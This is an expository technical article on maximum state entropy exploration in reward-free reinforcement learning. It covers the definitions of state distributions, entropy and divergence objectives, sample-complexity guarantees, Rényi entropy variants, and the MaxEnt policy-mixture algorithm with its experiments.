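# Maximum state entropy exploration in reinforcement learning: gathering data and pre-training policies without a reward

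## What does it mean to maximise the entropy of visited states?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. Maximum state entropy exploration trains the agent in an environment that offers no reward. The agent learns to spread its visits as evenly as it can over the states it can reach, and the Shannon entropy of those visits measures how even they are.

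### Acting without a reward

In *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning via State Entropy Maximization*, Mutti (2022) uses a tennis lesson to explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The child is the agent, and her movements are the actions. The racket, ball and court belong to the environment, and each arrangement of ball, racket and child is a state. The coach's feedback is the reward.

At each time step, the agent observes the current state s and takes an action a, and the environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. One run of the agent from a starting state is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon T. Ordinary reinforcement learning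 adds a reward function r(s,a), which assigns a number to each action in each state, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Mutti points out that engineers usually write the reward function by hand, that a careless design produces the wrong behaviour, and that solving one task helps little with the next. In the tennis story, a lazy coach leaves a child to hit a ball against a wall for a week. She then learns the forehand faster than a child whose coach drilled him in it from the first day. The week at the wall corresponds to the reward-free setting.

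*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the strict version of this setting. During an exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes without a reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data alone. An adversary may have chosen the reward function, so the data must be sufficient for any task. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the same protocol and judges an algorithm by how many exploration episodes it needs before the planned policy comes within a set error ε of the best one.

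Much of the applied work follows a looser version, which Mutti describes as unsupervised pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In this version, the agent may keep acting after it is given the reward. It can interact freely with the environment during pre-training but only sparingly during fine-tuning, so long and inefficient exploration can still be worthwhile if many later tasks make use of it. In both versions, the environment stays the same and only the reward is new.

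All this leaves open what the agent should do while it has no reward. One answer is to maximise state entropy, which requires a precise description of the states a policy visits.

### Three ways of counting visits

If we run a policy many times, the fraction of runs in which the agent is in state s at time step t tends to a probability dₜ(s). To get one distribution for the whole policy, we have to combine these probabilities across time steps, and the literature contains three ways to do this.

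The discounted distribution weights early steps more heavily:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ dₜ(s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to one. The same distribution describes where the agent is when its run stops, if every step carries a chance 1 − γ of being the last. The stationary distribution ignores the early steps and takes the limit of dₜ(s) as t grows, which exists when the agent's movements settle into a steady pattern. The finite-horizon distribution is a plain average over an episode:

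d(s) = (1/T) Σ dₜ(s), summed over t = 0 to T − 1.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) presents the three together and uses the finite-horizon average in its experiments.

Researchers disagree about which distribution to use. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, object that a discount factor imposes a time scale of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 that is about 100 steps, so a state that takes a thousand steps to reach gets almost no weight, even though the point of exploring is to reach such states. They therefore use the stationary distribution. *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* (2024) considers the discounted measure more desirable to learn, but grants that the exponentially shrinking weight of late steps makes this hard in practice.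 Mutti et al. (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, argue for the finite horizon. The choice seems to depend mostly on how the agent will gather its data. The finite-horizon average describes what the dataset will contain if the experimenter resets the agent every T steps, while the stationary distribution describes it if the agent runs without resets. The finite-horizon average approaches the stationary distribution as T grows.

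All three are averages over repeated runs, so a policy can have a perfectly even state distribution while each episode covers only a small part of the environment. Whether each episode should also cover states evenly is a separate question. Remembering earlier states would help a policy do that.

### Entropy as closeness to uniform

The Shannon entropy of a state distribution d is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s),

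summed over all states. It is zero when the agent is always in one state. With S states it can reach at most log S, and it does so only when every state has probability 1/S. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and an entropy of H bits corresponds to an even spread over 2 to the power H states.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, makes the link to evenness exact. For the uniform distribution u, with u(s) = 1/S,

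KL(d‖u) = Σ d(s) log (d(s) / (1/S)) = Σ d(s) log d(s) + log S = log S − H(d).

Hence H(d) = log S − KL(d‖u). Since log S does not depend on the policy, raising the entropy by some amount lowers the KL divergence from uniform by the same amount. When the layout of the environment makes perfectly even visits impossible, the best policy is therefore the one whose state distribution has the smallest KL divergence from uniform.

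Writing the objective as a divergence lets us replace the uniform target with another distribution. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) minimises the divergence from any chosen distribution over states, which reduces to maximising state entropy when the target is uniform. A roboticist might instead give dangerous states a low target probability. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) also considers the divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(u‖d). This divergence is infinite if the agent never visits some state, so minimising it may encourage full coverage more strongly than maximising entropy does.

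Several related objectives have nearly the same name. Adamczyk and colleagues maximise the entropy over state-action pairs, which encourages the agent to visit every state and try every action there. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) sums the entropies of the visit distributions at each time step instead of taking the entropy of their average, and also considers the entropy of whole trajectories as a separate objective. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) notes that existing work usually fixes one criterion in advance, most often entropy or a divergence, and proposes a family of concave criteria with adjustable weights. Concavity gives diminishing returns, so another visit to a familiar state is worth less than a visit to a rare one.

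### An example with three states

In a simple example, an agent can go left or right in every state. From the start, going left leads to state A, where the agent stays whatever it does next. Going right leads to a junction, where left leads to B and right leads to C. We count only the state the agent occupies at step 2, which must be A, B or C.

If the agent chooses uniformly at random each time, it ends in A half the time and in B and C a quarter of the time each. The entropy of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. An even spread over three states has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so random actions fall short by 0.085 bits, which is the divergence of their state distribution from uniform.

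To close the gap, let the agent go left from the start with probability p and keep choosing evenly at the junction. State A then has probability p, and B and C have (1 − p)/2 each. The entropy works out at

H = h(p) + (1 − p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy's slope in p is log₂ ((1 − p)/p) − 1, which is zero when (1 − p)/p = 2. The best policy therefore goes left with probability 1/3, which gives each of the three states probability 1/3 and an entropy of 1.585 bits.

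The shortfall of 0.085 bits grows in larger environments. If the right-hand exit leads to ten junctions in a row, 1,024 end states lie on that side and only A on the other. Uniformly random actions still take the agent to A half the time, so the entropy of its final state is 6 bits, the same as for an even spread over only 64 of the 1,025 end states. The maximum is just over 10 bits, which the agent reaches by going left in only one of every 1,025 episodes on average and spreading its other visits evenly over the remaining end states.

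The three-state version also shows that the best policy depends on how visits are counted. If the agent can never leave B or C, just as it can never leave A, the stationary distribution is the step-2 distribution, and the best probability of going left is still 1/3. The discounted distribution with γ = 0.9 lowers this probability to about 0.28, and the average over steps 0, 1 and 2 lowers it to about 0.26. Both include the visits to A at step 1, and in both, passing through the junction adds to the entropy, so the agent has less reason to go left. Maximising the sum of the state entropies at steps 1 and 2 instead raises the probability to about 0.41.

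### State entropy is not action entropy

The phrase "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" usually refers to something else. Its best-known method is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced for tasks that do have a reward. The method maximises the expected sum, over time steps, of

r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)).

The second term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its current state, and the temperature α sets its weight relative to the reward. With this bonus, the agent succeeds at the task while acting as randomly as it can.

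Without a reward, it is easy to see how the action-entropy bonus differs from state entropy. When every state offers the same number of actions, choosing uniformly at random maximises the bonus, because it gives each state the highest possible action entropy. In the three-state example, this policy has an action entropy of 1 bit at the start and 1 bit at the next step, and a state entropy of 1.5 bits. The policy that evens out the states raises state entropy to 1.585 bits, but its action entropy at the start is only h(1/3) = 0.918 bits. In the example with 1,024 end states, the policy with the highest state entropy has an action entropy of about 0.01 bits at the start, so it is almost deterministic there. As Mutti notes, reaching some states takes a specific sequence of actions, which a policy that treats all actions alike will rarely produce.

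By the chain rule for entropy, the entropy over state–action pairs equals the state entropy plus the action entropy averaged over the visited states. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) weights these two terms separately, so action entropy alone, state entropy alone and their sum are all special cases.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) compared action entropy with state entropy in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a manipulation task with a reward, giving one agent an action-entropy bonus and another a state-entropy bonus, and after training placed an obstacle on the best path. The agent with the state-entropy bonus often went round the obstacle and still solved the task. In their account, action entropy mostly adds noise along a single dominant path, so blocking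 that path can defeat the agent, whereas state entropy can spread visits over several good paths. The experiment tests robustness when there is a reward, not reward-free exploration, but it does show that the two bonuses lead to different behaviour.

In work on language models, "policy entropy" means the uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the tokens of a response, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) defines it. Each token is an action, so this is also action entropy rather than state entropy.

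### Why no fixed reward expresses the aim

In general, there is no reward function whose best policy is the one that visits states evenly, so we cannot find that policy by giving a standard algorithm a reward to maximise. The expected reward of a policy, Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), is linear in d, where d(s,a) is the probability of each state–action pair. The distributions that policies can produce form a convex set with flat faces, and a linear function always attains its maximum at a corner of such a set, where a deterministic policy lies. Entropy is curved, so its maximum can lie in the interior.

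In the example, suppose A, B and C give fixed rewards at step 2. Going left gives A's reward, and going right gives at most the larger of B's and C's rewards. If one side gives more, the best policy always goes to that side. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including the one that always goes left and has a state entropy of zero. So no choice of the three rewards makes the even spread the only optimal solution. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that, for some environments and some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal solutions as the objective. It uses negative entropy as an example, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy and the entropy objective may have none.

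If each state gives a reward of −log d(s), the average reward is exactly H(d). But d depends on the agent's policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does, and for this reason Lee and colleagues say that maximising it is not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the three-state agent starts with uniformly random actions. The reward is then 1 bit in A and 2 bits in each of B and C. An algorithm that treats these rewards as fixed will stop visiting A, and the new distribution (0, 1/2, 1/2) has an entropy of 1 bit, down from 1.5 bits. When the agent visits all three states equally, each gives a reward of 1.585 bits. If these rewards stay fixed, every policy earns the same average reward, so the reward alone cannot keep the agent at the even spread. Hazan and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing the policies that a series of such rewards produces.

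### Origins and uses

The objective in its present form dates from the work of Hazan and colleagues, who asked what an agent might usefully learn in an environment without rewards, and from that of Lee and colleagues shortly afterwards. Exploration bonuses were already common by then. Some rewarded the agent for reaching states it had rarely visited, others for transitions it predicted badly. Lee and colleagues objected that these bonuses lacked an explicit measure of good exploration and faded during training. For instance, a bonus of one over the number of visits shrinks towards zero once the agent has visited every state many times, and training then leaves behind no single policy that explores. Maximising state entropy is meant to produce such a policy.

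Researchers have since used the method in three ways. The first is to build datasets. The agent stores its transitions, someone later adds a task's reward to them (relabelling), and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the stored data without acting again. Adamczyk and colleagues propose their explorer as a source of such data for tasks whose rewards are rare. The second use is to train an agent that can reach any state on request, or that can produce a policy for a newly specified reward without further training. The third use is to keep the exploring policy and continue training it once the task is known. Mutti et al. reported that a policy with high state entropy made later reward-based tasks easier to learn in continuous control, where the agent moves a simulated body.

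## Why should even coverage help when the task is not yet known?

An offline learner can estimate only what its data contain. Suppose a robot explores a building without a reward and never opens one of the doors. If its later task is to fetch something from behind that door, no planning method can work out the route from the stored transitions. The robot does not know which room will matter, so it guards against the worst case by visiting all of them. The formal version of this argument supports coverage, but with a measure other than Shannon entropy.

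### What a planner needs from the data

Some states are almost impossible to reach, so *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* first defines which of them the agent may ignore. A state is δ-significant at a given time step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In the paper's toy example, even the best policy reaches one of the states with probability only 10⁻⁶, so the agent may ignore that state when δ = 10⁻⁵.

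Ignoring such states is safe because they contribute little to the expected total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and T steps per episode, a state that no policy reaches with probability above δ at a given step can change that total by at most Tδ. Over S states and T steps, this adds up to at most ST²δ. If we allow the planner an error of about ε, setting δ = ε/(2ST²) keeps the loss from ignoring these states to at most ε/2.

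For every significant state, the data must satisfy

P(s,a) ≤ 2SAT · μ(s,a)

for each action and every policy. Here A is the number of actions, P(s,a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s at the given step, and μ(s,a) is the same probability for the explorer that gathered the data. The inequality limits the damage from estimation errors, because a new policy meets any badly estimated transition at most 2SAT times as often as the explorer did. Given such data from roughly T⁵S²A/ε² episodes, a planner can estimate the transition probabilities by counting and then solve the estimated environment. With high probability, its policy comes within 3ε of the best one for every possible reward function at once.

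This criterion does not require the agent to visit all states equally often. If the best policy for reaching one state succeeds once in a thousand episodes, the criterion allows that state to be a thousand times rarer in the data than a state the agent can reach every time. To meet the criterion, the paper's explorer learns, for each state and time step, a policy that reaches that state as often as possible, and then gathers data with a random mixture of these policies.

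Preparing for every reward takes more episodes than preparing for one known reward. The paper proves that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AT²/ε² episodes, whereas SAT²/ε² are enough when the reward is known from the start. The extra factor of S comes from environments in which one state leads to many others with almost equal probabilities. For a single known reward, the agent needs only the average value of what comes next. If the reward is chosen after exploration, an adversary can pick one that exposes an error in almost any part of the transition probabilities, so the agent has to learn all of them.

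### Average log-probability is not entropy

An appendix to the paper asks whether the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues would also meet the criterion. The guarantee it uses concerns the quantity

L(d) = (1/S) Σ log d(s),

the average log-probability of a state, with every state counted equally. It is easy to see why a high L brings coverage. Let d* be the distribution with the highest L, and mix into it a tiny share of the visits of some other policy π. The mixture cannot score higher than d*, and taking the derivative turns this into

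Σ d_π(s)/d*(s) ≤ S.

No term in the sum is negative, so each is at most S. This means no policy visits any state more than S times as often as d* does. This is the same kind of bound as in the criterion, but it does not yet cover actions.

A real algorithm only approximates the maximum of L, so the appendix calculates how small the error must be. If some policy visited a state more than 4S times as often as the explorer, mixing in a share of about 1/S of that policy would raise L by an amount on the order of 1/S. If the explorer's L is closer than that to the maximum, no policy can visit any state more than 4S times as often as the explorer does. The number of trajectories grows as S²A divided by the cube of the permitted error, so an error of 1/S makes it grow as S⁵A. For 100 states, S⁵ is a million times S². The paper shows that this many trajectories suffice, but leaves open whether a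 sharper analysis could prove that fewer are enough.

L and Shannon entropy weight states differently. Entropy weights each log-probability by how often the agent visits the state, so an unvisited state contributes nothing. But maximising L is the same as minimising the swapped divergence KL(u‖d), which is infinite if the agent misses a state. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* distinguishes the two objectives, referring to a "reverse entropy", and proves that maximising ordinary entropy takes fewer samples than reward-free exploration.

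A policy can come very close to the maximum state entropy and still never visit the only state with a reward. In an environment with 1,001 freely reachable states, visiting all of them equally often gives an entropy of ln 1001 = 6.9088 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Leaving out one state and visiting the other 1,000 equally often gives ln 1000 = 6.9078 nats, which is only about 0.001 nats lower. An algorithm that stops within 0.01 nats of the maximum could leave out nine states.

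The exact maximiser of Shannon entropy would not leave out any of them. The weakness matters because algorithms stop before reaching that maximum, and because in most environments the agent cannot choose its state distribution freely and has to trade visits to one state against visits to others.

### Rényi entropy and rare states

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, replaced Shannon entropy with a family of entropies that respond more strongly to rare visits. The Rényi entropy of order α is

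H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ d(s,a)^α,

which they apply to state–action pairs and use with α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1 it becomes Shannon entropy, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the logarithm of the number of pairs the agent ever visits.

Rényi entropy with a small α gives the agent a strong reason not to neglect any state completely, because the first few visits to a missing state raise it more than they raise Shannon entropy. In the 1,001-state example, leaving out one state lowers the entropy by 0.001 nats for every α, since an even spread over n outcomes always has entropy log n. If the agent then gives the missing state one hundredth of its even share, it recovers about 6% of the lost entropy in the Shannon case, 19% with α = 0.5, and 70% with α = 0.1.

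For very small α, Rényi entropy is also directly related to the average log-probability. If d gives every outcome a positive probability, expanding the definition gives H_α(d) ≈ log n − α KL(u‖d), where n is the number of outcomes. Rényi entropy of a very small order therefore ranks policies almost exactly as L does.

Zhang and colleagues motivate their choice with environments where each action always has the same result. One sample of every state–action pair is then enough to learn how the environment behaves, so they measure how many transitions the agent must draw, on average, to see all the pairs. This is the coupon collector's problem, and the number grows quickly when any pair becomes rare. They also apply this measure to a two-state environment where only one action leads from the first state to the second, and it succeeds only one time in ten. The policy with the highest Shannon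 entropy takes that action 58% of the time and needs 88 draws on average to see all four pairs. With α = 0.1, the policy takes it 71% of the time and needs 39 draws, close to the minimum of 32. A search over about 100,000 two-state environments found none where Shannon entropy did better than α = 0.1.

The objective includes actions because covering states alone can leave transitions untried. In a five-state chain, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The policy with the highest state entropy is deterministic, so it never tries five of the ten state–action pairs. If a later task rewarded one of those pairs, the planner would have no data on it. A policy that maximizes entropy over state–action pairs with α = 0.5 sees all ten in about 43 draws on average.

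Their main theorem covers environments with random transitions. It takes one policy for each time step, chosen to maximise the Rényi entropy at that step, and gathers episodes with a random mixture of these policies. The number of episodes that suffices for planning under any reward is, up to constants and logarithms,

(T²SA/ε)^(2(β+1)) · T/A, with β = α/(2(1 − α)).

As α approaches 0, this bound becomes T⁵S²A/ε², the same as in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, but with T exploring policies instead of separate ones for every state and step. At α = 0.5 it is T⁷S³A²/ε³, and as α approaches 1 it grows without limit. The proof therefore does not cover Shannon entropy, which could still work because this is only an upper bound. The theorem also assumes that the policies maximise the entropy exactly, and it does not count the experience the agent needs to learn them.

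### From the formula to a trained explorer

To optimise the objective with a neural network, Zhang and colleagues derive its gradient. Up to a positive factor, it is

E[∇ log π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) + r(s,a))], with r(s,a) = d(s,a)^(α−1),

where Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of r that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The part with Q is the usual policy gradient for the intrinsic reward r, which is large where visits are rare. With α = 0.5 the reward is 1/√d, much like the older exploration bonus of one over the square root of the visit count. The other part favours actions the agent rarely chooses, and in practice the researchers replace it with an action-entropy bonus, which is less noisy. Because r depends on the policy, the algorithm estimates d again in every iteration and recomputes the rewards of recent transitions before updating the policy.

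The first experiments used MultiRooms, a grid world in which the agent sees only what is in front of it and must open doors to move between rooms. After exploring without a reward, the agent gathered a dataset. The researchers then placed a reward at each of 20 random locations in turn and trained a policy for it offline. With the Rényi explorer, 8,000 transitions were enough for an average score above 80% of the optimum. The method of Hazan and colleagues and two curiosity methods that reward prediction errors each needed 16,000 to reach that score. Exploration was better with an order of α = 0.5 than with α = 1, while α = 0 was less stable and slightly worse.

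The most relevant result for the worst-case argument is the score on the least successful reward, as a fraction of the optimum and averaged over five runs:

| Objective during exploration (α = 0.5) | 2,000 transitions | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over state–action pairs | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| State entropy plus action-entropy bonus | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
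| State entropy alone | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

State entropy alone did much worse, as the five-state chain would suggest, but a simple action-entropy bonus made up most of the difference.

They also tested the method on five Atari games and two simulated bodies, planning with each environment's own reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the policy planned from the Rényi explorer's data scored 8,100 points, compared with 4,740 using data from random network distillation, the stronger of the two curiosity methods in that game. The Rényi explorer had the higher average in six of the seven environments and was slightly behind in Gravitar (1,850 against 1,890). Some of these margins are weak evidence because scores varied widely between runs. In Private Eye, the explorer averaged 6,820 points with a standard deviation of 7,058 over five runs. The comparison also doesn't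 include a Shannon-entropy version, so the evidence that a lower α helps comes mainly from MultiRooms.

Other objectives penalise neglect even more. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* gives each state–action pair a weight μ and uses the intrinsic reward (μ/d)^ρ, with ρ at least 1. With equal weights, ρ = 1 gives the average log-probability. With ρ = 2 and weights that reflect how random each transition is, the objective becomes the average error in the estimated transition probabilities, so noisier transitions receive more visits. As ρ grows, the objective increasingly depends only on the worst-covered pair. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) still describes maximal entropy as the standard formulation of coverage, but proposes its own kernel-based measure.

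### The best starting point for an unknown reward

The argument so far has been about data. When the agent will continue training on the new task, we can instead ask which state distribution it should start from. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) answers this for an idealised learner.

The learner starts with state distribution ρ. An adversary then chooses a reward for each state, and the learner moves to a new distribution ρ′. The learner's loss is the reward it still misses compared with the best achievable distribution, plus KL(ρ′‖ρ), which measures how far it moved. Let ρ⁺ be the best distribution for the chosen reward. The learner can always move straight to ρ⁺, where it misses no reward, so its loss never has to exceed KL(ρ⁺‖ρ). For any achievable ρ⁺, the adversary can rule out a loss below KL(ρ⁺‖ρ) by setting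 the reward to log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), because moving to ρ⁺ then minimizes the loss. The best starting distribution ρ therefore minimizes the largest value of KL(ρ⁺‖ρ) over all achievable ρ⁺.

If the agent can stay in any state, the adversary can put all the reward on a single state s, and the penalty is −log ρ(s). The uniform distribution minimizes the largest penalty, so here the best start is also the distribution with the highest entropy. A start that left out one of the 1,001 states would have an infinite worst-case penalty.

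In other environments the two can differ. In the earlier example, going left leads to state A and going right leads to a junction before B and C. Suppose a coin toss now decides between B and C. To visit all three states equally, the agent must go left a third of the time, and if the reward is at A, the cost is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Going left half the time gives the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which has lower entropy but a worst-case cost of only 1 bit. The agent can't control the coin, so no task can require it to reach B rather than C, and there is no benefit in treating them as separate destinations.

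The result comes from a study of skill learning, in which an agent learns a set of different behaviours without a reward. These methods often maximise the mutual information between skills and states, which is high when the skill can be identified from the states the agent visits. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average state distribution of such skills is the best start in the sense above. The skills do not solve every task, because there are generally at most S distinct skills, while the number of policies that are best for some reward can grow exponentially with S.

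The proof depends on an adaptation step that no practical algorithm can carry out. The learner moves directly from one state distribution to another, without gathering data or working out which changes to a neural network would produce the move. The researchers describe this model as somewhat unrealistic. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a broad starting distribution to help ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not predict how much faster learning will be.

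### Worst cases and typical tasks

All these guarantees are for the least favourable reward, which is rarely the task people set. If every later task depends on the same ten of 1,001 freely reachable states, even coverage spends only 1% of its visits on them. An explorer that knew this could gather the same evidence with about a hundredth of the data. The weights in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* are one way to use such knowledge. Even a short list of possible rewards might reduce the data needed, since the proof of the S²A lower bound relies on the agent having to prepare for every possible reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether such a list would help.

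A claim about typical tasks would need a probability distribution over tasks, and none of these arguments includes one. If the only reward were equally likely to be in any state, even visits would also give the dataset the best average chance of containing it. But someone who trains a simulated robot usually wants it to walk or pick things up, and most of the positions its limbs can take have little to do with either. The arguments make a good case for broad coverage when nothing is known about future tasks, but experiments are needed to show whether it also beats more selective exploration on the tasks people choose.

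## How can an objective without a fixed reward be optimised, and at what cost?

The reward −log d(s) changes whenever the policy changes, and an agent that treats it as fixed can end up with less entropy than it started with. Most algorithms for maximising state entropy use this reward anyway. They differ in how they update it, which largely determines how many episodes they need.

### Entropy is concave in the visits, not in the policy

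In a small environment, a policy is a table of action probabilities. Adjusting the table until the entropy stops rising may get stuck at a local peak below the highest one, because entropy is not a concave function of the table. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points, which rules out such lower peaks.

Hazan and colleagues use a six-state environment to show that entropy is not concave in the policy. In a similar environment, the agent starts by going left or right to one of two junctions. The left junction leads to X or Y, and the right junction leads to Y or Z. One policy goes left a third of the time and then always to X, and at the right junction it chooses evenly between Y and Z. A second policy goes right a third of the time and then always to Z, and at the left junction it chooses evenly between X and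 Y. Both policies reach X, Y and Z equally often, so the entropy over these three states is 1.585 bits. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that reaches X, Y and Z with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy to 1.561 bits.

The drop occurs because the probability of reaching a state is a product of action probabilities, and averaging the two policies' action probabilities does not average these products. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each episode and follows one of the two original policies to the end, its state distribution is the average of theirs, which is uniform. Entropy is concave in the state distribution, so a mixture of this kind always has at least the average entropy of its components.

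It therefore makes sense to search over distributions instead of policies. In the discounted case, the achievable distributions over state–action pairs are those with d(s,a) ≥ 0 that satisfy, for every state s,

Σ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′).

The sum on the left runs over actions, the sum on the right over all pairs (s′,a′), and d₀ is the distribution of the starting state. The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side adds up the episodes that start in s and the transitions into it. Any d that meets these constraints is produced by some policy, which we recover by dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s. With a finite horizon, similar equations link the distribution at each time step to the one before.

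All these constraints are linear, so maximising entropy under them is a standard convex optimisation problem with one unknown per state–action pair. A solver can handle it if the environment is small and every transition probability is known. Neither condition usually holds for a robot or a video game.

### Adding one policy at a time

Hazan and colleagues avoid the large convex problem by turning it into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. They use the conditional gradient method, also called Frank–Wolfe. To maximise a concave function over a convex set, the method replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the point in the set where the tangent is highest, and moves part of the way there.

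Here each point is a state distribution. A tangent is linear in the distribution, so its slope acts as an ordinary reward. The slope of the entropy with respect to d(s) is −log d(s) − 1, and the −1 makes no difference because it is the same in every state.

The algorithm, known as MaxEnt, keeps a weighted mixture of policies. To run the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. From an arbitrary first policy, the algorithm repeats four steps:

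1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward of about −log d(s).
3. Find a policy that is nearly optimal for this reward.
4. Add it to the mixture with weight η, and multiply the older weights by 1 − η.

In the earlier example with end states A, B and C, uniformly random actions give the distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The rewards are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so going to B or C is equally good. Suppose the planner returns the policy that always goes to B. Adding it with weight 1/5 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and an entropy of 1.522 bits. C now has the highest reward, at 2.32 bits against 1.32 for the others. Adding the policy that always goes to C with weight 1/6 gives each state probability 1/3 and brings the entropy to its maximum of 1.585 bits.

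The weights 1/5 and 1/6 suit this example, but the paper uses the same step size in every round. With a weight of 1/5 each time, the second round would end at (0.32, 0.32, 0.36), with an entropy of 1.583 bits. A third round that added a policy going to A would overshoot and lower the entropy to 1.537 bits. Smaller steps overshoot less but need more rounds. In their conference slides, Hazan and colleagues describe a version that gives all policies equal weight, so each new policy is added with a smaller weight than the one before it.

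The method is still in use: *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* applies it to a family of coverage objectives, assuming known transitions. In each episode the agent follows the policy that maximises the current gradient, and the accumulated record of visits replaces the mixture.

### The two oracles and the guarantee

The theory treats steps 1 and 3 as black boxes, called oracles. The density oracle must estimate the probability of every state to within ε₀. The planning oracle must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε₁ of the best. In practice the planning oracle can be any reinforcement learning algorithm that works well enough.

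The reward −log d(s) is infinite in a state the mixture never visits, and in rarely visited states a tiny error in d causes a large error in the reward. Hazan and colleagues therefore replace log d(s) with log(d(s) + σ) for a small constant σ. An unvisited state then has a reward of log(1/σ), and the entropy changes by at most Sσ, where S is the number of states.

With this smoothing, they prove that the mixture comes within ε nats of the maximum entropy after

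(400 S/ε²) · log(10 log S/ε)

rounds. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, this is about 25 million rounds, each with a step size of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For objectives that are smooth to begin with, the number of rounds grows only as 1/ε, up to a logarithm, and does not depend on the number of states.

The proof relies on the tangent lying above the entropy everywhere, so at the best distribution the tangent is at least as high as the maximum entropy. The planner's new policy does at least as well on the tangent as the best distribution, up to the oracle errors. Moving the current distribution a fraction η of the way towards the new policy's distribution closes at least a fraction η of the remaining gap, apart from those errors and a loss of order η² due to curvature. The gap keeps shrinking until it is as small as the errors. Smoothing makes the curvature finite, but it can still be as large as 2/σ. Since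 σ has to be proportional to ε/S, the steps must be very small.

If the transitions are unknown, the agent must build both oracles from experience. The planner treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough, and it assigns the highest possible reward to all other states. Its policy is then either nearly optimal or likely to reach an unknown state soon. The agent can reach unknown states only a limited number of times, and the planner keeps its transition counts from one round to the next.

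The density oracle has to start again in each round because the mixture has changed. It runs the new mixture and counts visits, which takes on the order of 1/ε₀² episodes. The theorem requires ε₀ proportional to ε²/S, so each round takes about S²/ε⁴ episodes. Over S/ε² rounds this comes to S³/ε⁶ episodes, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes the oracle needs by 64. The planner adds S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) episodes, where A is the number of actions.

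### Experiments on a car, a pendulum and an ant

Hazan and colleagues tried the algorithm on three simulated control problems: MountainCar, a weak car in a valley; Pendulum, a rod that a motor can swing; and Ant, a four-legged body that can walk across a plane. They divided the two-dimensional state spaces of MountainCar and Pendulum into grids of 10 × 9 and 8 × 8 cells, respectively, and counted the visits to each cell. The planner was a policy-gradient algorithm with a small neural network, and in each round it started from the previous round's policy.

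Ant has 29 state variables. The density estimate used only the x and y position and a random projection of the other 27 variables to five dimensions. With 16 bins for each position variable and 15 for each projected dimension, this gives about 194 million cells. The planner, soft actor-critic, took all 29 variables as input.

In all three environments, the entropy rose from round to round, and the agent soon learned to reach the accessible states. As the Ant mixture grew, it visited more distinct positions in the same number of steps, averaged over 20 runs. The only baseline was an agent that acted at random, so the results do not show whether the method explores better than other exploration methods.

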